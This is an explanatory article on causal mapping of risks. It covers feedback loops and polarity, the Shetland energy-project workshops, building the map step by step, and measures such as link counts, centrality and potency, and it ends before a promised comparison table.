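# Causal mapping as a qualitative risk-analysis technique: how it works, its benefits and its limits

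## What is a causal map of risks, and why draw one?

A causal map is a network of short statements connected by arrows, where an arrow from X to Y records someone's belief that X may lead to Y. Causal mapping means drawing and studying such a network. In risk analysis, the statements name things that could go wrong, and a group of experts usually draws the map in a workshop. The finished map shows which risks may lead to others, which have the most connections, and where a chain of risks loops back to its start. The technique is qualitative, so the arrows carry no probabilities.

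Causal mapping of risks developed in the management of large projects, and analysts have since applied it to pandemics and critical infrastructure. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) recommends it to companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that match or outperform people on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. The paper recommends causal mapping because it helps to combine different people's views and takes account of how events interact, reasons that would also apply to most of its other uses.

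### Statements, links and signs

Each node on the map is a risk statement, a short phrase that names an event or condition that could do harm. In *Accounting for systemic risk in analysis of crisis scenarios*, Gonzalez, Abbas and Paulsen (2024) use statements of roughly six to twelve words. They count anything that could do substantial harm as a risk, so the map can include dangers whose probability nobody can estimate.

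Their subject is a scenario from the Norwegian Directorate for Civil Protection in which a cyberattack cuts off all electronic communication in Norway for five days. Three of its risks make a small causal map:

- Emergency numbers and the emergency services' own network barely work.
- People cannot call an ambulance in the usual way.
- The public reacts with anxiety and fear.

An arrow between two statements is called a link. One link runs from the failing emergency numbers to the ambulance problem, and another from the ambulance problem to public fear. The last runs from public fear back to the emergency services, because frightened people need more help and, with the phones dead, they send messengers, who take up the time of rescuers already under pressure.

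A feedback loop is a chain of links that returns to its starting point, as this one does. Each trip round this chain makes matters worse, so it is a reinforcing loop, one that amplifies a change. When the change is harmful, a reinforcing loop is usually called a vicious cycle. A balancing loop counteracts a change. For example, public fear might prompt the municipality to send staff from door to door with reliable news, which then reduces the fear.

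Every link also has a polarity, or sign. The sign is plus if more of the cause brings more of the effect, and minus if more of the cause brings less of it. All the links among the three risks above are plus. Gonzalez and colleagues draw a minus link from "Telenor's network is robust and well protected" to the failure of that network (Telenor is a Norwegian telecommunications company). A minus link turns a rise into a fall, and a second minus link turns it back into a rise, so a loop with an even number of minus links (or none) is reinforcing and a loop with an odd number is balancing. The door-to-door news loop is balancing because it has one minus link.

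"More" is slightly ambiguous when the node is an event. More of a network failure could mean a more likely failure or a worse one, and the notation is the same for both. Gonzalez and colleagues read their minus sign as a lower probability of failure, whereas a link into public fear is more naturally read as a change in how much fear there is.

A facilitator runs the workshop and helps the group structure the map. Participants often use a group support system, software that lets them enter statements and links onto a shared map at the same time, often anonymously. The potency of a risk is the number of vicious cycles it is part of, and Gonzalez and colleagues would treat the most potent risks first. A fuzzy causal map, which most papers call a fuzzy cognitive map, gives each link a weight so that analysts can compute effects.

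### What a risk register leaves out

Many organisations keep their risks in a risk register, a list that usually scores each risk separately for likelihood and impact. This works well enough for risks that have little to do with one another. But in *Systemic risk assessment*, Ackermann, Eden and colleagues (2007) objected that project risk registers do not account for interaction. Risks can cause and worsen one another, so that they form a system and can matter more together than the sum of the individual risks. The paper calls this risk systemicity.

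A little arithmetic shows how much can go missing. Say that a register gives each of two risks a one-in-ten chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that both happen is one in a hundred. If one of them happens exactly when the other does, the chance of both is one in ten. That is a tenfold difference in the probability of the bad combination, and the two rows of the register look the same in either case. (A causal map would not supply the one in ten either. It would record that somebody expects one risk to bring on the other.)

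A careful scorer can include knock-on damage in a register's impact scores, which helps with ranking. But if the score for the failure of the emergency numbers includes the harm done by missing ambulances, and missing ambulances also have their own row, the same harm is counted twice. The score also doesn't show the path by which the damage spreads, which a planner needs to know in order to block it. This way of scoring hardly works for a vicious cycle, because each risk on the cycle is a knock-on effect of every other.

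*Causal network topology analysis*, a paper on measuring the importance of causal interactions, says that risk assessments in organisations typically consider risk events one at a time and cover their causal context poorly. *The risk systemicity questionnaire*, from a European project on the resilience of cities, goes further and says that traditional tools treat risks only as independent events. All of these critics offer a mapping method of their own, so their descriptions of common practice warrant some caution. Gonzalez and colleagues at least went through a 2018 OECD review of national risk assessments in 20 countries. They found that none of the assessments reported systemic risks, although New Zealand included the idea in its key definitions, and they acknowledge that governments may keep such analyses secret. The case against the register depends little on this evidence, though, because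 a list with one score per row has no place to record interactions between risks, however careful its authors are.

In its standard on risk assessment techniques, *Risk management* (IEC 31010, 2019), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) acknowledges that risk "cannot always be tabulated easily as a set of events" with their consequences and likelihoods. The IEC still includes risk registers among its techniques for recording and reporting, and it describes causal mapping as a way to find links and interactions within a list of risks. A group can therefore start with its register and draw the arrows that the register has no place for. According to the IEC, the practical benefit is an integrated programme of treatment instead of a separate remedy for each risk.

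### From political leaders to late projects

The idea that people act on an internal map of the world is older than causal diagrams. Causal Map (2025), a maker of mapping software, traces it to the psychologist Edward Tolman's 1948 work on cognitive maps in rats and men, and to George Kelly's personal construct theory of 1955. Kelly held that each person uses a private system of distinctions to make sense of events and anticipate what will happen next.

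The political scientist Robert Axelrod turned the idea into a method in *Structure of Decision* (1976). His maps showed how political leaders reasoned about cause and effect, and an appendix by Margaret Wrightson gave rules for coding causal links from documents. Axelrod mostly called them cognitive maps, although every link was causal. A year later, Michel Bougon and two colleagues drew maps of this kind with several members of the Utrecht Jazz Orchestra and merged them into one.

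Colin Eden, a management scientist, applied the technique to decisions that organisations still had to make. His cognitive mapping was based on Kelly's theory and began with how one person interpreted a problem. He and his colleagues then extended it to groups. Over time they came to prefer the name "causal mapping", which is stricter because a cognitive map may also contain non-causal links, such as membership of a category.

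Causal maps came to be used for risk analysis through work on projects that had already gone wrong. In the 1990s Terry Williams, Fran Ackermann and Eden, at the University of Strathclyde, used maps to work out why large projects had run so far over budget and schedule. IEC still lists this forensic use, and notes that establishing causality can be critical when the parties make claims against each other. Ackermann and colleagues report that one multinational, for which they had analysed several massive cost overruns, became convinced that risk systemicity mattered and asked them for a tool to use on future projects. The resulting Risk Filter identifies areas of risk exposure and gives a framework for investigating them. By the end of May 2003 nine divisions had used it on more than 60 major projects, with 450 respondents. These figures are evidence that the company adopted the tool, but they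 don't measure whether its later projects overran any less.

### Where the map sits in a risk assessment

The IEC's catalogue follows a companion standard, ISO 31000, which divides risk assessment into three steps: identification, analysis and evaluation. Assessors first find the risks and their sources, then try to understand the risks' causes, consequences and likelihood, and finally decide whether each risk is acceptable or needs treatment.

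Causal mapping is a risk-analysis technique. IEC groups it with the techniques for analysing dependencies and interactions. The only other technique in that group is cross-impact analysis, in which experts estimate how the occurrence of each event would change the probability of the others. Koessler and Schuett follow IEC's classification but warn that some techniques contain elements of more than one step. Mapping seems to include some risk identification, because participants who have to explain how one event leads to another tend to think of events that nobody had mentioned. It does not include risk evaluation, because a map does not show how much risk is acceptable.

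An IEC table of indicative characteristics rates the technique as needing moderate expertise, which means a training course of more than two days, and medium effort. It lists the technique for tactical and operational decisions, but not strategic ones. Users have applied it well beyond that range, for example to a five-day blackout of a whole country's communications.

Several other diagrams look similar to a causal map. A mind map branches out from a central topic, and its lines mean only that one idea belongs with another. A causal loop diagram has the same arrows and signs as a causal map, but its nodes are variables that can rise and fall, and its purpose is to explain how a system behaves over time. A causal map keeps people's own statements and need not contain a loop. A fault tree starts from a single failure and works backwards through "and" and "or" conditions. Koessler and Schuett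 complain that this reduces the causes to binary events in linear chains. A bow tie diagram puts one event at its centre, with causes on the left and consequences on the right, and is mainly used to check the controls between them. A Bayesian network is the closest to a causal map with numbers. Each node has probabilities that depend on its direct causes, but the network may not contain loops, so it cannot represent a vicious cycle as a cycle.

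### Whose beliefs are these?

In most definitions of a causal map, a link from X to Y means that someone believes X influences Y. Causal Map notes that authors vary in how openly they acknowledge this, and that some write as if their arrows showed causation itself. When Axelrod mapped one leader's reasoning, it was clear whose beliefs the map showed, but this is less clear when a dozen people build a map in a workshop.

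Eden argued in 1992 that there is a useful ambiguity about what a collective map represents. If a group builds the map together and agrees on it, one can plausibly call it a map of what the group thinks. That claim is harder to defend if an analyst interviews the members separately and combines their maps afterwards, as with the jazz orchestra, because the members may never have seen the result. Agreement in the room does not completely remove the difficulty. People let a link stand because it falls outside their field or because someone senior proposed it. The finished map merges many views and may not match any one member's thinking.

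This matters most for feedback loops. Gonzalez and colleagues first drew only the links they found in the directorate's text, and their software detected no loops. Then co-author Sigurd Paulsen, the crisis manager of the municipality of Kristiansand, added a handful of links he thought obvious, including two of the three in the ambulance example. The vicious cycle appeared only when the map combined his beliefs with the directorate's scenario.

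When a larger group merges its views, the map can contain a loop that no single member had in mind. A dispatcher might supply one link, a doctor the next and a police officer the last, each knowing nothing about the other two links. If all three are right, and the statements they share mean the same thing to each of them, the loop is real. Finding such loops is one of the best reasons to merge people's views. But if "the public reacts with anxiety and fear" means worried queues outside the hospital to the doctor and riots to the police officer, the links connect only on the map. Real and false loops look identical there, so the group has to go through the loop link by link and ask what each person meant.

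## How does a group of experts build the map?

A group usually builds a causal map of risks in seven steps. The organisers frame a question and choose the participants. The participants put forward risks, and the facilitator sorts them into clusters. The participants then draw the links between the risks and rate those with the most connections. Afterwards they can review the map. An energy project in the Shetland Islands, off the north of Scotland, shows how this works in practice.

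Shetland had no electricity connection to the mainland, and the power station that supplied most of its energy needed replacing. Scottish Hydro Electric Power Distribution, which runs the local network, designed the Northern Isles New Energy Solutions (NINES) project to try out ways of using more renewable energy and to inform the design of the new power station. Whatever the company chose would have to work for at least 20 years. Ackermann, Howick and colleagues ran three workshops on the project's risks, each with 8 to 16 people and lasting four to five hours, which they describe in *Managing projects in an uncertain and volatile world* (2012). Their journal version of the case, *Systemic risk elicitation* (2014), is one of only two works that IEC cites for causal mapping. It stresses involving a wide range of stakeholders, meaning people with an interest in the project.

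### Framing the question and choosing the people

The organisers start with a focal question, which defines what counts as relevant. *Learning from Mixed OR Method Practice* (OR is operational research), a later evaluation of the Shetland work by Howick, Ackermann and colleagues, gives a typical example about the risks and opportunities for designing an energy system that would meet Shetland's foreseeable needs. This question is broad enough to cover politics, money and staffing. A question about the reliability of the new equipment would have produced a much more technical map. The wording also leaves open what a successful design would be, which an islander and a network engineer may well have seen differently.

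Next the organisers decide whom to invite. IEC calls for participants from a range of disciplines and warns that a poor choice can leave vital areas off the map. It also expects the final report to explain how the organisers chose the participants, which lets readers judge what the map might be missing.

Each Shetland workshop had different participants. The project team, made up of university researchers and the company's project managers, attended the first. Islanders, including councillors and wind farm owners, attended the second, and the company's technical staff attended the third. Ackermann and colleagues could not include the regulator or a key supplier, and some other people who should have taken part could not make the dates. These gaps were awkward because, they write, the trouble in projects with large overruns often came from risks to do with suppliers, customers and contractors,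 while project managers tend to concentrate on technical and financial risks. Other participants can still name a supplier risk, but they know less about what might cause it.

### Gathering and clustering the risks

The Shetland participants worked in pairs, and each pair shared a laptop running a group support system called Group Explorer. They typed in any risk they could think of, and every statement appeared on their own screen and on a large public one, so pairs could build on each other's ideas. The facilitator asked for political, environmental and strategic risks as well as technical ones. A separate computer showed her which participants were contributing.

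As the statements came in, she sorted them into themes. Clustering keeps a growing screen of text readable and shows where the group has said little, which can prompt people to add more. At the end of this step the group has a sorted collection of risks with no links between them, similar to a risk register without the scores.

Pairing probably makes the wording of statements clearer, because somebody else has usually understood each one before the whole group sees it. But a participant with an odd or embarrassing worry has to get a partner to accept it first. The Shetland papers do not discuss either effect.

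The wording matters because participants will soon have to attach arrows to these statements. Much of the usual advice comes from Ackermann, Eden and Cropper (1993), in *Getting Started with Cognitive Mapping*, a guide to mapping how one person sees a problem. Most of its rules carry over to a group's map of risks:

- Put one idea in each statement, in no more than about 10 to 12 words. If a statement contains two risks, nobody can tell which of them an arrow refers to.
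- Keep the contributor's own words, and name the people or organisations involved.
- If the meaning is unclear, ask "rather than what?" and record the answer as a contrast.
- Avoid "need", "ought", "must" and "want".

One worry that came out of the Shetland workshops was whether there would be skilled staff to run the finished system. "Staffing" would be a poor way to record it, because the word could refer to recruitment, pay or training. "Too few engineers on Shetland can run the new system" is better, but it still leaves some doubt about what the problem is. If the contrast is "enough islanders trained to run it", the contributor is worried about local skills. If it is "engineers flown in whenever something breaks", the worry is about distance and weather. These would have different causes and so different arrows. (Mappers write the contrast after three dots, which stand for "rather than",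 a convention that The Open University also teaches.)

The rule against "need" keeps people from stating a remedy instead of the problem. "We need more engineers" leaves out what would go wrong without them. In the guide's example, a person says "we need a new computer to sort production problems", which makes the computer sound like a goal when it is only one way of sorting out production.

One of the guide's rules is to phrase statements as actions where possible, starting with a verb such as "ensure" or "increase". This works for a map of options, where each statement is something a person might decide to do. It works badly for a risk map, because most risks are not choices. There it makes more sense to name a definite event or condition.

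People also tend to repeat an idea in slightly different words. The mapping guide by Ackermann and colleagues recommends checking that the statements concern the same issue, then keeping one and attaching all the links to it. Duplicates are probably more common when many people type at once. If the group leaves them in, each copy gets only some of the links, and an important risk can look like several minor ones.

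### Drawing the links

Once the participants have no more risks to add, they consider how the risks affect one another. In the Shetland workshops, they could enter links at their consoles, and the developing map appeared on the public screen. The facilitator mostly gets people to explain the links they draw. This step produces a network and, as both IEC and Ackermann and colleagues report, some new statements.

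The simplest way to decide an arrow's direction is to read it aloud both ways. "The supplier goes bankrupt, which may lead to late delivery" makes sense, and the reverse is much less plausible. If both readings are plausible, the group may have found a loop of two risks, but it should first check whether something else causes both. For example, a storm can stop the ferries and bring down power lines, so the two problems often occur together, although neither has to cause the other. The arrows should then run from the storm to each problem.

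Under the first of the 1993 guide's two rules for the direction of arrows, an arrow runs from a means to the end it serves. On a map of risks, it runs from a cause to its consequence. If the group follows the guide's layout, which puts ends at the top of the page, the arrows point upwards and the worst outcomes appear at the top.

The other rule is that arrows run from specific items to the general one they contribute to. This needs some care on a causal map. An arrow from "the battery fails" to "key equipment fails", for example, would show only that the first is an example of the second. If somebody thinking of the main generator then adds an arrow from "key equipment fails" to "the whole island loses power", anyone who follows the arrows will conclude that a failed battery may black out the island, even if nobody in the room believes it. It is safer to draw separate arrows from the battery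 and the generator to whatever each of them could cause.

The group also has to decide whether a link is direct. A good test is to ask how the first risk would lead to the second. Suppose someone draws an arrow from "the regulator delays its decision" to "the old power station breaks down". When asked how, they explain that the company would have to run the old plant past its planned closing date. That intermediate step belongs on the map as its own statement, with one arrow leading into it and another leading out.

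The original arrow may then be redundant. To find out, the group can ask whether a delay would still make a breakdown more likely if the company closed the old plant on time and hired temporary generators. If not, the group should remove the direct arrow. If it would, perhaps because uncertainty also makes the company put off repairs, there is a second route, and the group should add its missing step too. Redundant arrows make risks look more connected than they are, which distorts the later analysis. They also hide opportunities to intervene, such as hiring the generators. The group could always ask "how?" again, but it seems reasonable to stop when a further step would not suggest anything new to do.

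Some statements will still have no arrows. The guide recommends asking why, because the isolation is often a clue to how the person sees the issue. It may also mean that the risk is unconnected to the others, or that the group ran out of time.

Ackermann and colleagues counted the statements and links on each Shetland map. The last column follows from their counts:

| Workshop | Statements | Links | Links per statement |
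|---|---|---|---|
| Project team | 145 | 150 | 1.03 |
| Islanders | 207 | 290 | 1.40 |
| Technical staff | 156 | 197 | 1.26 |

The first map has very few links for its number of statements. Joining 145 statements into a single network takes at least 144 links, so if that map was all in one piece, it had only six more than the minimum. It would have had almost no alternative routes from one risk to another and very little room for feedback loops. On the same assumption, the islanders' map had 84 links more than the minimum and the technical staff's map had 42.

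The paper attributes the difference to the first workshop being a pilot, in which the group spent more time on themes. The team changed this for the later workshops. That explanation is plausible, but part of the difference may have another cause. The team seems to have counted after adding material from follow-up interviews, and it held none for the pilot. The paper attributes the size of the islanders' map to the larger number of people at that workshop, which also seems likely, though three workshops are limited evidence.

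Even the islanders drew only 290 arrows among their 207 statements, about 0.7% of the 207 × 206 = 42,642 possible arrows, counting each direction separately. Considering every possible arrow for one second each would take almost twelve hours. People draw the links that occur to them, so a missing arrow usually means that nobody proposed it, rather than that the group considered it and disagreed. Cross-impact analysis avoids this problem by asking experts about every pair of events, but the work grows quickly. For only ten events, IEC counts 90 judgements per expert.

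### Rating the key risks

In the Shetland groups, the facilitator picked out the risks that both affected many others and were affected by many others, and asked the participants to rate only those. The participants again worked mostly in pairs. The combined ratings then appeared on the public screen, and the pairs explained their choices to one another.

They first rated each risk's impact on the project if it occurred, from 0 for the risk that would have the least impact to 100 for the one that could have the greatest. They then judged each risk's probability over the next six months and over the longer term up to 2013, when the company was due to confirm its final mix of energy sources to the regulator. Using two periods helps a manager tell which risks need attention now and which can wait. This step produces a short list of risks that need careful management.

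The ends of the impact scale depend on the risks in the list, so a score of 0 does not mean that a risk is harmless. For the same reason, a score of 60 from the islanders may not represent the same amount of harm as a score of 60 from the technical staff.

Choosing the key risks by their links saves a lot of time, but a risk with few arrows would not reach the rating stage, even if it could do severe damage by itself. The facilitator could guard against this by letting each pair nominate one more risk from anywhere on the map. The choice also depends on how well the group linked the risks, so the short list from the pilot is less reliable than the other two.

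### Reviewing the map afterwards

The workshops lasted only four or five hours, and one Shetland participant said the group should have spent more of that time finding risks. That would have left less time for linking them. The team tried to make up for the short workshops by sending out workbooks afterwards, with sections of the map arranged by theme, so that participants could add risks and change links when they had time.

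Participants sent back very little. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that other work took priority after people left the room, and that the workbooks were new to them and not an established part of how their organisations worked. The interviews went better. Howick and colleagues report that the team interviewed 17 participants after the workshops and used what it heard to extend the maps. A conversation therefore seems to be a better way to review a map than a form, although neither paper reports how much the interviews added.

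The team never merged the three maps. The client preferred to keep them separate because the mix of people in each workshop helped to explain what that group said. Points that came up in all three maps carried more weight. Keeping the maps separate is reasonable for a client who wants to understand different stakeholders, but it meant that no map could show a loop if the islanders described some of its links and the engineers described the others.

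A map also goes out of date, and IEC suggests repeating workshops at regular intervals. The Shetland team planned to bring back the same stakeholders after 12 months, but it held one further workshop, with the technical staff, 13 months after their first.

Participants' feedback was mostly favourable. One said the workshop had "covered lots of potential risks that we hadn't thought about before". Another contrasted the workshop with the company's traditional method, in which similar people prepare the assessment each time and "go where you know". These comments are encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the people asking the questions had also run the workshops, and the quotations in the 2012 paper illustrate benefits it had already listed.

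The two men who managed the project for the company disagreed somewhat about the workshops. The first praised the "wider range of perspectives" and expected the workshops to influence how the company later thought about risk. His successor found it hard to give an example of any effect on day-to-day risk assessment, though he thought people might have changed their behaviour without noticing. The company reported that the workshops had affected which risks it covered in its assessments, including those it sent to the regulator, and it used risk workshops in later projects. Howick and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know what would have happened without the workshops, because there was no control group.

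### Sticky notes, silent writing and interviews

A group can also build its map with much less equipment. IEC allows anything from sticky notes to specialised software. Sticky notes are cheap, need no training, and let people move a risk by picking it up, but they have to redraw the arrows whenever a note moves. Large maps are also difficult to build on paper. According to the 1993 guide, 30 to 40 statements usually fit on a sheet of A4, and mappers who spread a map over several sheets lose time and miss links between them. At that density, the islanders' 207 statements would have filled five to seven sheets. A wall has more room, but somebody still has to type everything up before a computer can search the map for loops.

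Software also makes the analysis faster and more accurate, as Pyrko and Dörfler point out in *Using Causal Mapping in the Analysis of Semi-structured Interviews*. But the organisers need the equipment and someone who can run it while managing a discussion. Some newer tools work over the internet. In *Elicitation, analysis and mitigation of systemic pandemic risks*, Gonzalez, Eden and colleagues (2021) used one called strategyfinder in workshops with sixteen experts from health care and other sectors.

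Anonymity is one of the main arguments for using software, because it lets a junior engineer question a manager's favourite scheme without being identified by others in the room. The organisers may still be able to identify contributors. The Shetland software kept a second-by-second log that included who had entered each item, and people working in pairs knew what their partners had written. Sticky notes are less anonymous than software unless the facilitator collects and shuffles them and nobody recognises the handwriting.

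Organisers also have to decide whether participants should see one another's risks while still thinking of their own, as they could in Shetland. An open screen prompts new ideas and reduces duplicates, but it may also steer the group. If the first few statements are all about the cost of cables, people may go on thinking about cables. The alternative is blind generation, in which everyone writes alone before anyone sees the results, as in the nominal group technique, another method in the IEC catalogue. This keeps the first ideas independent, so it means more when six people name the same risk. However, the facilitator has more duplicates to merge, and participants can't build on one another's half-formed ideas. A group could do both by writing silently for ten minutes before the screen opens. The Shetland workshops all seem to have used the open screen, so they provide no evidence of which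 method finds more risks.

Finally, the organisers can interview the experts one at a time instead of holding a workshop. An analyst maps each person's account and then merges the maps. Interviews suit people who can't all meet on the same day, and might have allowed the organisers to include the Shetland regulator and supplier. According to IEC, they also give an in-depth picture of what could happen. The 1993 guide adds that people feel freer to raise politically awkward issues when they know their map will stay confidential. Interviewing twelve experts for an hour each takes 12 hours of their time in total, compared with 60 for a five-hour workshop.

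This makes the analyst's job harder later, when deciding which statements mean the same thing without the interviewees there to ask. The interviewees also can't react to one another. Pyrko and Dörfler describe how, in a live session, the group develops everyone's contributions together, and people can discuss a statement on the screen without confronting the person who wrote it. An analyst who merges maps can recover some of these benefits by taking the combined map back to the interviewees, ideally as a group.

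## What can be read off the finished map?

Once a group has finished its map, an analyst can learn a fair amount just by counting the arrows and following them. A small map can be analysed by hand. Take an invented construction project with six risks:

- A: a supplier is late
- B: the project is behind schedule
- C: staff work overtime
- D: staff make more errors
- E: there is more rework
- F: costs overrun

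The group has drawn eight links, and seven of them are plus. The late supplier puts the project behind schedule (A to B), so staff work overtime (B to C). Overtime tires staff, who then make more errors (C to D). The errors lead to rework (D to E), which puts the project further behind (E to B). Overtime and rework both cost money (C to F, E to F). The eighth link, from overtime back to the schedule (C to B), is minus because the extra hours reduce the delay.

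Eden, Ackermann and Cropper (1992), in *The Analysis of Cause Maps*, warned that there may be no general way to analyse such maps, because people draw them by different conventions and the meaning of any result depends on the purpose. In risk analysis, the purpose is usually to decide where to act first, and some analyses support that decision much better than others.

### Counting links

| Risk | Links in | Links out | Total |
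|---|---|---|---|
| A: supplier late | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B: behind schedule | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| C: overtime | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| D: errors | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| E: rework | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| F: costs overrun | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The delay and the overtime have the most links, with four each. The delay has three direct causes and one direct effect, and the overtime has one cause and three effects. A risk with many links in is probably hard to prevent, since blocking one cause leaves the others, while one with many links out may be worth preventing because its effects spread. The total combines causes and effects, so it is better to look at the two columns separately.

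Link counts also leave out everything more than one step away. Some measures of centrality, meaning how important a node's position in a network is, include more distant nodes. Banxia Software's *Decision Explorer User's Guide* (2017), the manual for a widely used kind of mapping program, describes a measure that gives a statement 1 point for each immediate neighbour, 0.5 for each statement two steps away, 0.33 for each one three steps away, and so on. On the example map, the delay has three neighbours (A, C and E) and two risks two steps away (D and F), so it scores 3 + 2 × 0.5 = 4.

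Overtime and rework also score 4, although rework has fewer links than overtime. The delay and overtime no longer rank above rework because two arrows join them to each other, and this score counts neighbours instead of arrows. It also ignores the direction of the arrows, so cost overruns, which cause nothing else on the map, get the same 3.33 as errors.

There is some evidence that central nodes are important. *Quantifying a Systems Map* (McGlashan, Johnstone and colleagues, 2016) analysed a diagram of the causes of childhood obesity and found that known drivers of obesity were among the most central. But people who already know that something drives obesity will probably draw more arrows around it, so the measure may partly reflect what the group believed at the start. The Shetland facilitator used high counts to pick out risks for further discussion, which is a good use of them, but a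 high count is a weak reason to spend money on a risk.

### Following the arrows

In mapping software, a head is a statement with no links out and a tail is a statement with no links in. On a map of risks, the heads are the end outcomes and the tails are the root causes. In the example, the only head is "costs overrun" and the only tail is the late supplier.

The lists of heads and tails need checking before anyone relies on them. Banxia Software notes that statements often appear as heads because someone forgot to link them, and its program also lists statements with no links at all as heads. A tail may only be the point where the group stopped asking why; in the example, nobody has said what makes the supplier late.

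Removing a root cause is a good way to prevent its effects, but it may not end them once they have started. The Open University's *Multiple-cause diagrams* points out that other causes or feedback loops can sustain them. For example, overtime, errors and rework could keep the project behind schedule even after the supplier starts delivering on time.

The analyst can also choose any risk and trace back to everything that leads to it. Gonzalez and colleagues did this in the cyberattack scenario to isolate what made the crisis harder to manage politically. In the example, tracing back from cost overruns picks up all five other risks, while tracing back from errors picks up everything except cost overruns.

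*Analysing the map*, a guide to another mapping program, PRSM, suggests useful variations. Tracing back from two outcomes and keeping only what appears in both traces gives their shared causes, where one treatment might help with both outcomes. Tracing forwards from a proposed treatment can reveal side effects. A manager who plans to cut overtime would find that overtime leads to errors and extra cost, but is also how the project catches up.

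A path from one risk to another means that someone thought each step could happen. It doesn't follow that the whole chain is likely, or even that all the steps could happen on the same occasion.

### Splitting a large map into clusters

Banxia Software puts the limit for a readable map at around 40 statements. To help with larger maps, its cluster analysis looks for clusters of statements that have many links to each other and few to the rest of the map. Each statement goes into exactly one cluster.

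A facilitator clusters statements by subject during the workshop, whereas the computer clusters them only by the links between them. Comparing the two sets of clusters can show how risks in different subjects are connected. If a cluster based on links contains half the staffing risks and half the procurement risks, the two departments probably shouldn't plan separately.

The computer's clusters can also be trivial. In the example map, the split that breaks the fewest links separates the late supplier from everything else. It breaks only one link and reveals nothing useful. Banxia recommends caution because the analysis relies on the map being comprehensive, which it says is never the case. A few missing arrows could make two closely related topics look unrelated. According to the guide, the analysis can reliably indicate only how densely the statements are linked. If a map can't be split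 into clusters, the group has to work on it as a whole.

### Finding the loops and their signs

To find the feedback loops, a program starts at one risk and follows the arrows, never visiting a risk twice, until it returns to the start or runs out of arrows. It then does the same from the other risks and discards duplicate loops. In the example, the only arrow from the delay leads to overtime. From overtime, one arrow leads straight back to the delay, another leads back through errors and rework, and a third ends at cost overruns, so the map has two loops.

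The long loop (B-C-D-E) has no minus links, so it is reinforcing. Delay leads to overtime, which leads to errors, rework and more delay. The loop would also amplify an improvement, since a project that caught up a little would need less overtime and so make fewer errors. The short loop (B-C) has one minus link, so it is balancing. Overtime therefore both relieves the delay and adds to it, and a reader can't tell from the signs alone which effect is larger.

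Balancing loops are easy to overlook in a discussion about what could go wrong. In the pandemic map by Gonzalez and colleagues, for example, fewer people travelling to work reduced fear, which led more people to travel to work.

Untrained people fail to recognise most of the loops in the causal structure they themselves describe, according to *Shed light on dark feedback loops!* (Schaffernicht, 2017), a study of how vineyard executives reasoned about strategy. The study had only nine participants, but the result is plausible because the links of a loop may come up at quite different points in a conversation. A computer search for loops is therefore worth running even on a small map.

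Some of the loops the search finds will be mistakes. One arrow drawn backwards can create a loop that nobody believes in, or hide a real one. Banxia also recommends using the search to correct wrong links, which it says are common in models of more than 100 statements.

### Computing potency

The example has only one vicious cycle, so the four risks on it (B, C, D and E) each have a potency of 1, and A and F have 0. This is not much help in choosing between the four. (In Banxia's program, "potent" means something else: a statement is potent if it feeds into many of a chosen set of statements, such as the main outcomes. Anyone comparing analyses from different software should check which meaning applies.)

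Suppose the finance manager adds one more link, from cost overruns to the late supplier (F to A). If the project runs over budget, the company pays the supplier late, and the supplier puts other customers first. This creates two new reinforcing loops, A-B-C-F and A-B-C-D-E-F. The ninth link therefore raises the number of loops from two to four and the number of vicious cycles from one to three. The delay and overtime now have a potency of 3, and the other four risks have 2.

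The new link also leaves the map without a head or a tail. Every risk now leads to every other, so tracing back from any of them returns the whole map. The analyst has to limit the trace to one or two steps to learn anything from it.

In their pandemic work, Gonzalez and colleagues used potency to set priorities. They found all the loops, then the risks that appeared in the most loops, then the links whose removal would break the most loops. After the experts proposed strategies, the analysts removed the treated risks from the map, as if the strategies had worked, and repeated the analysis to find the next priorities. Since some strategies would fail in practice, the team recommended treating several potent risks at once.

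On the nine-link map, removing the delay, overtime, or the link from delay to overtime breaks all three vicious cycles. Banning overtime, for instance, would remove that link, but it would also break the balancing loop, so staff could no longer use overtime to catch up. Potency counts only vicious cycles, so it doesn't reflect any good a risk or link may do. Weakening the link from overtime to errors, perhaps with a cap on hours or a second inspection, might be better. That would break only two of the three vicious cycles, but staff could still make up lost time.

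### Does potency depend on how freely people draw arrows?

A loop exists only if every one of its links is on the map, so loop counts are very sensitive to how many links people draw. If two groups have the same view of the same six risks, but one is twice as likely to draw any given link, that group will draw twice as many links on average. If each link is also an independent choice, it will average four times as many loops of two risks and 64 times as many loops of six. A map with all 30 possible links among six risks has 409 loops, and a map with every possible link among ten risks has 1,112,073.

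The pandemic map's total of over four million loops shows that the experts saw many connections, but the number depends heavily on which connections they thought were worth an arrow. Loop counts from different groups are not comparable unless the groups used a similar standard for drawing arrows.

The number of links per statement gives a rough check. Ackermann and colleagues took this ratio as a sign of how strongly the Shetland participants thought the risks affected one another. Georgiou (2009) reports in *A graph-theoretic perspective on the links-to-concepts ratio expected in cognitive maps* that the school of mapping associated with Eden expects 1.15 to 1.20 links per statement. Two of the three Shetland maps were above that range and the pilot was below it. The example map has 1.33, or 1.5 with the finance manager's link.

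Georgiou objects that a tree-shaped map can never reach the expected ratio, and that a map that reaches it may still be barely connected. The ratio also can't correct a loop count, because loops depend on where the arrows go. For example, if six risks are placed in a fixed order and each has an arrow to every later one, the map has 15 links but no loops.

Another problem with potency is that it gives every loop the same weight. *Finding the Loops that Matter* (Eberlein and Schoenberg, 2020) uses the equations in simulation models to measure how much each loop contributes to a model's behaviour. One of the models, Urban Dynamics (1969), has 43,722,744 loops. The search found 20,172 of them, and fewer than 200 of those each accounted for at least 0.1% of the behaviour. If risk maps are similar, most of the loops in a potency score hardly matter, and the analyst can't tell which ones do because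 a causal map has no equations.

Thinning out the overlapping loops by keeping a small set of short ones that together use every link can omit loops that matter. Eberlein and Schoenberg show this with a model of a three-way arms race. The model has eight loops, and the shortest set of this kind contains six. The two it leaves out are the long loops that run through all three parties, and these dominate the model's behaviour from about time 50 onwards. The short loops matter more earlier in the simulation, so no single ranking would be right throughout.

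### Are the rankings steadier than the counts?

Defenders of potency can reasonably reply to the point about density that a group setting priorities needs to know which risks come first, not the exact number of loops. If extra arrows raise every risk's score in roughly the same proportion, the ranking will stay the same.

As a small test, the table gives the potency of each risk on the original map, on the map with the finance manager's link, and on two further versions. One adds a link from delay to cost overruns (B to F), because the contract has a penalty for lateness. The other splits "errors" into design errors and building errors, each caused by overtime and leading to rework.

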